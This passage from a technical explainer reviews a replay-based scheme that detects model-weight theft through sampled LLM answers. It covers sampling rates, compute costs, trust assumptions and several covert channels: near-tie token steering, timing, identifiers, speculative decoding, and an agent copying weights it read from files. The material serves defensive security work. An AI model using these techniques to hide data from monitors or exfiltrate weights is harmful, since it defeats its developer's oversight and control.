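| 10% | 44 | about 1,200 |
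| 1% | 460 | 12,460 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 125,000 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 1.25 million |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so a sample of 460 works as well for a service that sends 500 million answers a day as for one that sends 50,000. Opinion polls are similar, in that a larger country doesn't require more respondents. In the reference deployment, with 500 tokens per answer, 460 checks a day cover about one answer in a million, and 12,460 cover one in 40,000.

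A thief can tamper with a smaller share of answers, but then the theft takes longer. Even at 16 bits per token, a 500-token answer carries only 8,000 bits, so moving 1 TB takes a billion tampered answers. A developer who checks one answer in a million would check about 1,000 of the tampered ones, however long the theft took.

Longer answers would reduce that number. If the thief used 50,000-token answers, 10 million would be enough, and the same sampling rate would pick only about ten. The developer can correct for this by making the chance of checking an answer proportional to its length.

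Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could watch any cell without the inmates knowing which. If the thief can't predict the checks and the developer knows who its customers are, the risk of being caught may deter theft even if the developer would not always detect it. They point out that deterrence fails if the thief can take everything in one go.

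### Including a tampered answer is not detecting it

One check is enough to catch a gibberish answer. But a careful thief's answer may differ from an honest one only in a few swaps between nearly tied tokens, and many honest answers contain mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor needed a median of 6 to 14 answers to detect the seed-blind attack, and 250 were too few for some seed-aware ones. Every answer in those attack streams came from the attacker, whereas a random sample from a whole service might contain 99 honest answers for each tampered one.

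Such dilution can defeat the monitor completely. With 125 calibration answers, the lowest bound it can set for any event is about 5.6%. If the thief tampers with 1% of answers, the share that triggers an event rises by at most one percentage point. For an event that honest answers almost never trigger, that share would stay far below 5.6%, and the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, however many answers it checked. With 10,000 calibration answers, the bound could be as low as 0.07%, and the same theft could push the share well above it.

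Monitoring each server separately also helps if the thief controls only some of them. Suppose 10,000 servers share the reference deployment's traffic equally, so each sends 50,000 answers a day. At a sampling rate of 1%, the verifier checks 500 of each server's answers a day. If one server used the seed-blind attack in every answer, the monitor would need 6 to 14 checked answers to detect it. The server would send 600 to 1,400 answers in that time, which is 17 to 40 minutes. At 0.12 bits per token, 1,400 answers would leak about 10 kilobytes, a tiny part of the weights but enough to hold more than 300 encryption keys.

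This plan requires 5 million checks a day across the service. That number depends mostly on how much evidence the alarm needs and how many servers the developer monitors separately.

### The computing bill

Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it because the verifier can score the whole text in one prefill pass. Rinberg and colleagues report that prefill has 3 to 5 times the throughput of token-by-token generation (decoding) for short texts, and up to 10 times in some cases. They cite Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a mathematical model of serving costs.

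If decoding a token costs g times as much as prefilling one, checking every answer adds

(I + O) ÷ (I + g × O)

to the computing bill, where I is the number of tokens in the prompt and O the number in the answer. With a fourfold gap, a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 500 give 1,000 ÷ 2,500, or 40%. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens the figure is 10,500 ÷ 12,000, or nearly 90%, because the server also prefills the prompt and the verifier saves nothing on that part. The table gives our arithmetic for checking every answer. Checking 1% of answers divides each figure by 100.

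| Tokens in and out | Gap of 2.3 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in, 500 out | 61% | 40% | 18% |
| 10,000 in, 500 out | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| 500 in, 10,000 out | 45% | 26% | 10% |

The table includes a column for 2.3 because measurements from working systems fall below the usual range. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports tests on H100 GPUs, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) covers the H20, a chip with much less computing power. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025. All three systems served DeepSeek's large mixture-of-experts models.

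| GPU | Input tokens per second per node | Output tokens per second per node | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 | 2.3 |
| H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 | 2.9 |
| H800 | 73,700, including cached tokens | 14,800 | 5.0 |

DeepSeek's gap looks larger because of prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the server loads the saved results instead of computing them again. Of DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens that day, 56.3% came from the cache. Without them, each node processed about 32,000 new input tokens per second, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 2.2.

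Caching reduces the computing needed to serve a model, but it may not help the verifier, which can't trust results saved by a compromised server. DeepSeek's throughput figures imply that serving the day's traffic, including 168 billion output tokens, took about 227 nodes. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives a daily cost of $87,072, which also works out to about 227 nodes at $2 per GPU per hour and eight GPUs per node. We calculate that replaying all the traffic without a cache would take about 279 nodes, or 123% of the computing used to serve it. A verifier with an equally effective cache of its own would need about 156 nodes, or 69%. Checking 1% of the traffic would therefore take between 0.7% and 1.2% of the computing used to serve all of it.

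A verifier that picks single answers at random will rarely find their prompts in its cache. It could pick whole conversations instead. The last prompt usually contains the earlier questions and answers, so one pass can score every answer in the conversation if the log has the seed for each.

Long reasoning traces, the working that some models write before an answer, lower the relative cost of checking because most of the tokens are output. But the verifier has to check the trace even if the customer never sees it, because every token of the answer depends on it. An attacker who could write any trace could steer the answer while every visible token still matched its seed. Checking a 500-token answer with a 500-token prompt and a 10,000-token trace takes 11,000 tokens of prefill, compared with 1,000 without the trace.

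Very long prompts take more computation per token, because the model compares each token with all the text before it. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured prefill on one A100 with Llama-3.1 8B. With vLLM, the time per token stayed nearly flat up to about 32,000 tokens, and a prompt of 112,000 tokens took 3.5 seconds. Hugging Face's standard software took 25.5 seconds and used 7.6 times the energy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest simple verifier code that engineers can inspect easily, but such code could take more time and energy on long documents.

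Ruf and Detyniecki also found that an output token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token under vLLM, but they ran one request at a time. A busy service decodes for many customers at once and shares each read of the weights among them, so a developer can't expect replay to save energy on that scale.

Slower trusted hardware also increases the number of nodes needed for checking. The H20 nodes prefilled at about a third of the H100 nodes' speed, although the two tests also differed in prompt length and set-up. With verifiers that slow, checking 1% of answers in the first row of the cost table would take about 2% as many nodes as serving, instead of 0.6%. Rinberg and colleagues would also accept ordinary processors or GPUs with a protected execution mode, but give no overhead figures for either. Cankaya's estimate of 30 or more server CPUs for 3,200 requests a day suggests that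 CPUs could handle 460 checks a day, but 5 million requests of the same length would take about 47,000 CPUs. A verifier that has to match every bit also loses the prefill saving, so checking 1% of answers would take about 1% as much computing as serving.

### Before sending, within minutes or later

A developer can hold each answer until the verifier has checked it, check a sample within minutes of sending, or audit the logs later. The table shows how much of 1 TB an attacker who controls every server could send before the developer stops the theft. We calculated these figures ourselves, assuming that an upload limit keeps traffic at its normal volume.

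| When the check happens | Extra wait for the customer | Sent first as gibberish, at 16 bits per token | Sent first as natural text, at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Up to the whole generation time, plus the check | Nothing, if the check rejects it | Only what passes the check |
| Within 10 minutes | None | 0.35% | 0.02% |
| After a day | None | 50% | 3% |
| After a week | None | All of it | 22% |

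If a thief could compress the weights fourteenfold, the shares would be 14 times as high. The thief could then send out the whole model as gibberish in under three and a half hours, well before a daily audit.

Without the upload limit, the number of servers matters far more. If 10,000 servers split a 1 TB model between them, each has to send only 100 MB, which takes less than a second over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Checking answers after they are sent can't stop this, but holding them until they are checked can. An upload limit can also stop it, because it applies to all the servers together.

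Holding answers until they are checked inconveniences customers, who are used to reading text as the model writes it. DeepSeek's service averaged 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a customer would wait about 24 seconds before seeing any of a 500-token answer. The replay should add much less time than that for a short text. The developer also has to check every answer, at the full cost in the tables above.

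Checking in short blocks would reduce the wait. At DeepSeek's speed, a block of 32 tokens takes about 1.5 seconds to generate. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the overhead of a similar process, which re-checks blocks of tokens during serving to make answers repeatable. Small blocks were inefficient to check, taking up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, or about 0.4 seconds over 500 tokens. Larger blocks took less time per token to check but wasted more work, since a mismatch forces the server to discard later tokens and generate them again. Regeneration added 6.8% to the number of tokens generated with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. The system addresses this by checking small blocks from many requests together.

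A developer could adapt this process by always sending the verifier's token where the two machines differ and making the server continue from there, which would leave the attacker no choice of tokens. But *LLM-42* addresses numerical noise, not a malicious server, so the developer would have to move the checks to a trusted machine and handle the extra traffic between that machine and the server.

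Checking within minutes is much easier to add to an existing service. If an attacker fills every answer with gibberish, the first check detects it. Even 460 checks a day, evenly spaced, come about three minutes apart. The developer then needs an automatic response, because ten minutes gives staff little time to read an alarm and act on it.

An audit after answers are sent can use spare computing at quiet hours and a verifier with almost no network connection. This is enough for slow leaks, which take many answers to detect anyway, but too late to protect small secrets. A 256-bit key fits into 16 tokens of gibberish, so only a check before sending could stop that message. Even then, a patient attacker could pass the key through near-ties over several answers.

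These methods work well together. A perplexity filter could block gibberish before users receive it, while replay checks a sample of answers within minutes and the logs remain available for longer audits. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest sending only the riskiest cases for extra checks. The developer could hold answers to new or suspicious accounts for checking and send other users their answers immediately.

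### What each response costs when the alarm is false

The mildest response is to discard a failed answer and regenerate it, which works only if the developer has held it back. A trusted machine should regenerate it with the original seed, so that the compromised server doesn't get another attempt. Judging by the honest traffic in Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests, a developer that regenerated every answer with a mismatch would redo 41% to 87% of its answers. With a token false-positive rate of 0.01% and independent errors, it would redo about 5% of 500-token answers, or 25 million a day in the reference deployment. A machine may be able to regenerate that many answers, but staff couldn't investigate 25 million alarms a day.

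A developer can use rate limits when the evidence of theft is weaker. Rinberg and colleagues propose reducing a customer's or GPU's output in proportion to how many suspicious tokens appear in it. An honest customer with unusual requests would get slower service but keep access. An attacker would lose bandwidth before the developer was sure of a theft.

Isolating a server reduces capacity. If each of 10,000 servers had its own monitor with a stream false-positive rate of 1%, the developer could expect to isolate up to 100 honest servers between calibrations. It could return them to service after an inspection, but would need spare servers in the meantime. If alarms came from every server at once, isolating them all would shut down the service, so the developer should decide in advance whether it is willing to do that.

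Investigations are the most expensive response per alarm. Sampling reduces the number of false alarms to investigate, because the verifier can't raise them about answers it doesn't check. With an answer false-positive rate of one in a million, checking 1% of answers produces about five false alarms a day, compared with 500 for checking them all. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that once staff have good evidence of a theft, they freeze the affected accounts and keys, preserve the logs, work out what the attacker could reach and replace the keys. If the attacker may have altered the current software, the team can replay answers with a version from before the break-in.

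### Finding ordinary faults

Most alarms will probably have innocent causes, but some of those causes are worth finding. The sampling bug at Anthropic in 2025 kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and put obvious syntax errors into code. Karvonen and colleagues cite a second case from that year, in which Moonshot AI compared companies that serve its open model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's calls to outside tools were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. Coarse statistics like these can reveal a difference without locating it, whereas replay identifies the tokens that don't fit.

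Faults are easier to detect than thieves because nobody is trying to hide them and many affect every answer from a machine. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, replay detected all the faults within a few thousand tokens when the server matched the verifier. Checking ten 500-token answers a day from each of 10,000 servers would cover 5,000 tokens per server. That is 100,000 checks a day, or 0.02% of the reference deployment's traffic.

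Replay finds a bug only if the verifier doesn't have it too. If both machines run the same faulty sampler, they will produce the same wrong tokens. Independent verifier code solves this problem, but on some models it also produces more benign mismatches, as happened with Qwen3-30B-A3B under Hugging Face's software.

Customers can run a limited version of the check themselves if the model's weights are public. They set the temperature to zero, so they don't need a seed, and replay the answers on a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small case study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B.

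## What must be trusted, and which channels stay open

Replay works only if the attacker who controls the inference servers doesn't also control the machines that check them. The verifier has to run its code faithfully, the log has to match what left the building, and the reference copy of the model has to be genuine. The attacker also mustn't know which answers the verifier will check. Rinberg and colleagues list these conditions as assumptions, but they are hard to meet against the attackers they have in mind, who are skilled enough that they would probably go after the verifier too. They want to move a developer from level 3 to level 4 on the five-level security scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Level 3 probably stops criminal syndicates and insiders, while level 4 probably stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions.

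### The verifier

An attacker who broke into the inference servers through a software flaw or a stolen administrator account may be able to use the same flaw or account against the verifier. A compromised verifier could approve every answer. The verifier also holds a full copy of the weights, so the attacker could steal them from there too.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that separate teams run several verifiers in isolated environments, so that an attacker has to break into each one. The verifiers' code can be slow and simple, because no customer is waiting for the results, and engineers can watch every change to it. In the most cautious version, the developer builds a second inference system only for checking, though independent software may produce more benign mismatches.

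The developer can also restrict what the verifier sends out. The table gives our estimates for a compromised verifier that makes 5 million checks a day, the number needed to monitor 10,000 servers separately at a 1% sampling rate.

| What the verifier may report for each answer | Bits per answer | Days to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1.6 million |
| Which of the monitor's seven events occurred | 3 | about 530,000 |
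| A 16-bit score for each of 500 tokens | 8,000 | 200 |

A higher event always triggers the lower ones, so the seven events have only eight possible outcomes and need only 3 bits. Detailed scores help engineers find faults, but they should stay on the verifier's side of the limit. Even pass-or-fail verdicts could carry a 256-bit key if there were 256 of them, so the developer shouldn't let outsiders see the verdicts.

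A stricter option is an air gap, where the developer disconnects the verifier from the network and opens a secure connection only at set times, to bring in logs and take out results. This suits audits done later better than checks that must finish within minutes.

### Confidential computing and plain processors

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest running the verifier in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that some GPUs and ordinary processors offer. The chip shields a program's memory from whoever administers the machine and signs a statement of which code is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, covers the design principles and security risks of this approach.

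The protection helps against someone who has taken over the host machine. But the signature only identifies the code, which may still have flaws, and the developer has to trust the chip maker. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking compliance with AI agreements between rival states, does not rely on such chips alone because, it argues, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. This objection is weaker for a company protecting its own weights, because the company already trusts its chip supplier with the inference servers.

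A verifier on plain CPUs could do without the GPU and its drivers, but Cankaya's emulator has so far reproduced only a small dense model.

### The log

Every check would pass if the inference server could log the model's actual output but send the customer something else, send text without logging it, or change the log afterwards. A machine outside the attacker's control therefore has to record the data as it goes out.

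In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the API server does this. It also lets a message leave only if the message answers a logged request. This rule prevents the inference server from initiating contact with an accomplice, but the accomplice can still send as many requests as their accounts allow.

The API server is risky to trust because it is exposed to the internet and has to process whatever customers send. An attacker who controlled both it and the inference server could bypass the log. *A system overview* proposes recording the traffic with network taps instead. These simple devices copy what passes through a cable, compute a hash of it and cannot be reprogrammed. They read the addressing and ordering information but never interpret the contents, so an attacker has very little to exploit. Several processors from different suppliers compute each hash and compare results.

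Such a tap can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins, so the data centre's owner has to specify which hashes belong to which answer. The owner must also either store the traffic or be able to reproduce it byte for byte. The draft describes a design that isn't yet ready for laboratory tests.

Once an answer is in the log, a hash ledger can reveal later changes. Rinberg and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Changing any record changes the final hash. The reference deployment sends 500 million answers a day, so its daily tree has 29 levels, and 29 hashes (under 1 kilobyte) can prove that an answer is in it. A trusted logging device signs the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they have encountered and periodically check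 that they are still in the ledger, so an attacker would have to alter many machines at once to hide a change.

In the paper's description, the inference server checks prompts, answers and models against the ledger as it loads them. That check is worthless if the attacker controls the server, so the API server or the verifier has to repeat it. A ledger also can't show that a record was true when it was added.

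### The reference copy and frequent updates

The verifier needs the same weights and code as an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues propose a second ledger for model releases, along with signatures that engineers check before deployment. These measures protect a release once it is in the ledger. If an attacker altered the weights or the sampler earlier, the verifier would replay the altered version and find nothing wrong.

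Updates make this harder. The developer has to keep every model release and code version for as long as it wants to audit old answers. Storing them is easy, since a weekly release of 1 TB adds only 52 TB a year. But the verifier's arithmetic has to match each code version. Cankaya's emulator, for example, copies an order of addition that changes between versions of PyTorch, the software library that many models run on. The developer also has to recalibrate the alarm after each update.

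During a gradual roll-out, two versions of the model answer customers at the same time. If the inference server were trusted to report which version it had used, it could choose between two sets of prescribed tokens. The version should therefore come from a trusted deployment record. Pausing replay during updates would also help a thief, who could wait for the pauses and send data then. At 1 bit per token, a thief could move 1 TB out of the reference deployment in 32 unmonitored days, even if those days were spread over several years.

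### The choice of answers

An attacker who could predict which 1% of answers the verifier would check could hide data in the other 99%, using the text's full entropy. Qwen3-30B-A3B's chat answers have an estimated 0.39 bits of entropy per token, and at that rate the theft would take about 83 days, instead of 370 under the leakage bound. An attacker who could make checks less likely for one customer would benefit in a similar way.

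The developer can prevent this by drawing the sample only after the log has recorded the answers. Rinberg and colleagues think that random selection inside a trusted execution environment is almost certainly good enough. They refer to a later section for details, but that section covers the seeds used to generate answers rather than how to select the sample. The details matter because the verifier's behavior could reveal the sample to the attacker, for example if it fetched data from an inference server only for the answers it was about to check.

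### How much software still has to be sound

With replay, the inference software no longer has to be free of exploitable bugs. This software is large, changes often and is optimised for speed, but even an attacker who controls all of it cannot exceed the leakage bound. The bound still depends on the API server or network tap, the seed generator, the ledger, the random selection and the verifier.

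Most of these can be small programs, but the verifier has to run the whole model. On a GPU, it needs the manufacturer's drivers and math libraries, and probably much of the same model code as the inference server. It is therefore hard to call the verifier a small trusted core, even if it is simpler than the system it checks.

*A system overview* deals with this by separating the heavy computation from the decisions that security depends on. Large machines rerun the model, and very small ones compute hashes, compare results and control what leaves. If several different large machines rerun the same answer, a compromised one can be detected because its result differs from the others. The developer then needs near-perfect software only on the small machines, provided the large ones don't share the same flaw. They might share one if, for example, they all load the same corrupted file.

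Bugs that let an attacker take control of the verifier are more worrying than bugs that make it miscalculate, because a miscalculation usually produces false alarms that engineers will notice, while a successful intrusion may produce no alarms.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large one to check, often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Whether replay still works depends on the rule for accepting proposed tokens.

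The simplest rule keeps only the tokens that the seed prescribes anyway, so the verifier can ignore the draft model.

A second rule preserves the large model's probabilities but not the individual draws. Suppose the large model gives a token a probability of 50% and the draft model gives it 70%. If the draft model proposes this token, the large model keeps it with probability 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 71%. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. The result depends on the draft model's proposal and on extra random numbers, so the verifier has to replay those as well.

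The verifier also needs to know where each group of proposals began, because the large model draws an ordinary extra token after a group it accepts in full. If the attacker could misreport these starting points, the verifier might have to accept either an ordinary draw or a speculative one. In the earlier example with four tokens, two independent draws differ 63.5% of the time. Text made up of such positions could carry up to 0.635 bits per token, at which rate the theft would take about 50 days. A fixed group size that the verifier knows in advance would remove this choice.

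The third rule keeps any proposal that is likely enough, which can increase the leak. Rinberg and colleagues say their framework needs only minimal changes to handle speculative decoding, but they didn't test this. vLLM 0.10, the version they refer to, didn't support speculative decoding natively. Until someone measures the leak, a developer worried about theft has good reason to choose the first rule.

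### Timing, errors and identifiers

Replay checks the tokens in a response, but an accomplice can also observe the response's other properties. The most obvious is timing, which an inference server can change by delaying its output. Rinberg and colleagues exclude such side channels from their analysis and recommend closing them separately.

The table gives our estimates of how much data several of these channels could carry in the reference deployment, with 500 tokens per answer. We assume that the accomplice reads every answer without error, so real leaks would be smaller.

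| What the attacker controls | Bits per token | Days to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of two delays at every token | 1 | 32 |
| A 128-bit identifier attached to each answer | 0.26 | 125 |
| One of 1,000 possible waits before each answer | 0.02 | 1,600 |
| Which requests fail, at an error rate of 0.1% | 0.00002 | 1.4 million |

The first two channels could each carry more than the 0.086 bits per token that replay allows, so a developer who left them open would gain little from checking tokens.

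Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace. A trusted machine such as the API server has to set a pace slow enough for the inference server to keep up. The wait before a reply begins can still vary. The developer could round it up to one of a few fixed values, which would make some customers wait slightly longer.

Identifiers, timestamps, token counts and everything else that accompanies the text are easier to handle, because the API server can generate them itself. The server can also replace detailed error messages with ones from a short fixed list and raise an alarm if too many requests fail.

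Replay already checks an answer's length if the verifier confirms where the model should have stopped. An eavesdropper without an account might still learn the approximate length from the size of the encrypted traffic. Rinberg and colleagues suggest padding or trimming messages to hide the length.

### Small secrets

Even if the developer closes these channels, a slow leak can still move something short, such as a 256-bit encryption key. At 0.01 bits per token, leaking the key would take 25,600 tokens, or about 51 answers of 500 tokens each. Those tokens would cost the accomplice 64 cents at $25 per million, the price a commenter assumed in *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*, an online discussion of the main paper.

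The developer is unlikely to notice. A verifier that checks 1% of answers has only a 40% chance of checking any of the 51, and a few swapped near-ties in one answer would prove nothing. The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested missed nearly all simulated attacks at about this rate, even though it checked 250 answers in a row.

Hiding the seed from the accomplice doesn't solve the problem. At our corrected estimate of 0.0003 bits per token for the strictest design, sending the key would take about 850,000 tokens and cost about $21.

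The danger is greatest when the key opens a copy of the weights that the thief already has, such as the stolen backup described earlier. The thief has then already moved most of the data through a channel that replay doesn't check.

The best protection is to keep the keys to backups off the inference servers. A server needs its own decrypted copy of the weights, but it doesn't need the backup keys. Rinberg and colleagues recommend hardware that protects the keys, strict limits on who can restore a backup, and new keys when a model moves from training to serving. Changing the key doesn't protect a backup that a thief has already copied, because the old key still decrypts it.

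Other short secrets need the same care, including passwords, the key that generates the random draws, and customers' private prompts. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits without compression. At 0.01 bits per token, leaking it would take 2.4 million tokens and cost $60.

### Routes that bypass the check

Many people and programs besides the inference servers have access to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a malicious developer, or someone using a developer's account, who copies a complete model to outside cloud storage with valid credentials. A fine-tuning job might also save weights in a folder that anyone on a shared cluster can read. Copying the weights in either of these ways produces no answer to a customer, so there is no output to check by recomputation. The researchers recommend giving developers only the access their work requires, using credentials that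 expire quickly, and requiring a review before anyone uses tools that expose a model's internals. Their analysis also excludes physical theft of the hardware.

Rinberg and colleagues note that a model can also reveal a secret through its normal behaviour. If a developer puts a password in the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, a customer might get the model to repeat it. The verifier has the same instructions, so it computes the same tokens. An AI agent that can open files creates a larger risk, because it could read part of the weights and copy them into its answer. The file's contents would be part of the logged prompt, so the replayed answer would match again. The developer has to keep secrets out of the model's instructions and limit which files it can open. A filter might also catch raw data in the answer.

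Distillation also uses the model's real answers, so recomputing them would only confirm that they are genuine. Limiting queries per customer and access to the model's probabilities slows distillation. As weight theft becomes slower and riskier, attackers may come to prefer distillation.

### Objections from readers

In the same online discussion, a commenter argued that a thief would find it easier to smuggle the weights out through the servers' own logs, because someone who can run code on an inference server can probably also reach its logs, and a few terabytes of logs wouldn't stand out. The person replying for the research team agreed that logs are a possible route. They said the team had concentrated on answers because a developer can't cap them without defeating the purpose of the data centre, whereas a secure site can greatly reduce the size and variety of its logs. They didn't say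 how large the necessary logs would be, at minimum, compared with the answers.

This doesn't weaken the leakage bound, but it affects which defence a developer should build first, because checking tokens achieves little while several terabytes of logs leave the servers unchecked.

The commenter also doubted that theft through answers would be worth the money. They calculated that stealing 1 TB at about 17.6 bits per token would take 57 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million, and suggested that training a new frontier model might be cheaper once replay slowed the theft. They seem to have counted each byte as one bit. With eight bits to a byte, the theft would take about 450 billion tokens and cost $11 million.

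The correction strengthens the commenter's argument. At 0.086 bits per token, the accomplice would pay about $2.3 billion, or $170 million if the thief could compress the weights fourteenfold. Without replay, ordinary chat answers could carry 0.39 bits per token, and the compressed weights would cost about $37 million. These sums would mainly deter thieves who pay, since a thief with stolen accounts could avoid much of the bill.

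Another reader asked about prompts such as a request for random numbers, to which almost any answer looks plausible. The team replied that the answer is still nearly fixed once the verifier knows the seed. At a temperature of zero, they had given Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more. Ten attempts produced only two numbers, 269 and 982. This answers the objection that an attacker could send any number, but the choice between two acceptable numbers could still carry 1 bit. The test therefore also suggests how an accomplice might find prompts with unusually many near-ties.

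A third suggestion was to remove the numerical noise instead of measuring it. The team replied that even perfectly repeatable answers would need a trusted log and a verifier, because a compromised server could still send something else. But repeatability would make any mismatch suspicious, so the developer could check fewer answers.

### Experience in real use

There is little public evidence of how replay performs in a working service. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for "practical insights drawn from implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but they don't say where he implemented it, on what scale, or with what results. They also describe their experiments as covering "production systems", although they ran open models on vLLM themselves.

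Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both the main paper and the later work on alarms. That shows interest from a company with weights to protect, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic uses the method.

The team estimates that one verification GPU for every 200,000 inference GPUs could detect a theft almost with certainty. This assumes that the thief tampers with about 1% of answers and that the verifier detects every tampered answer it checks. The second assumption fails if the thief uses only near-ties. A developer who monitors each server separately would also need far more checks.

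The team concedes that weight theft may not be a high priority for AI companies today. They expect companies to have a more immediate reason to adopt the method, which is that it can find faults in a running service. An early deployment might therefore produce detailed error reports and give engineers easy access to the verifier. The developer would have to restrict both before relying on the deployment to stop a thief.
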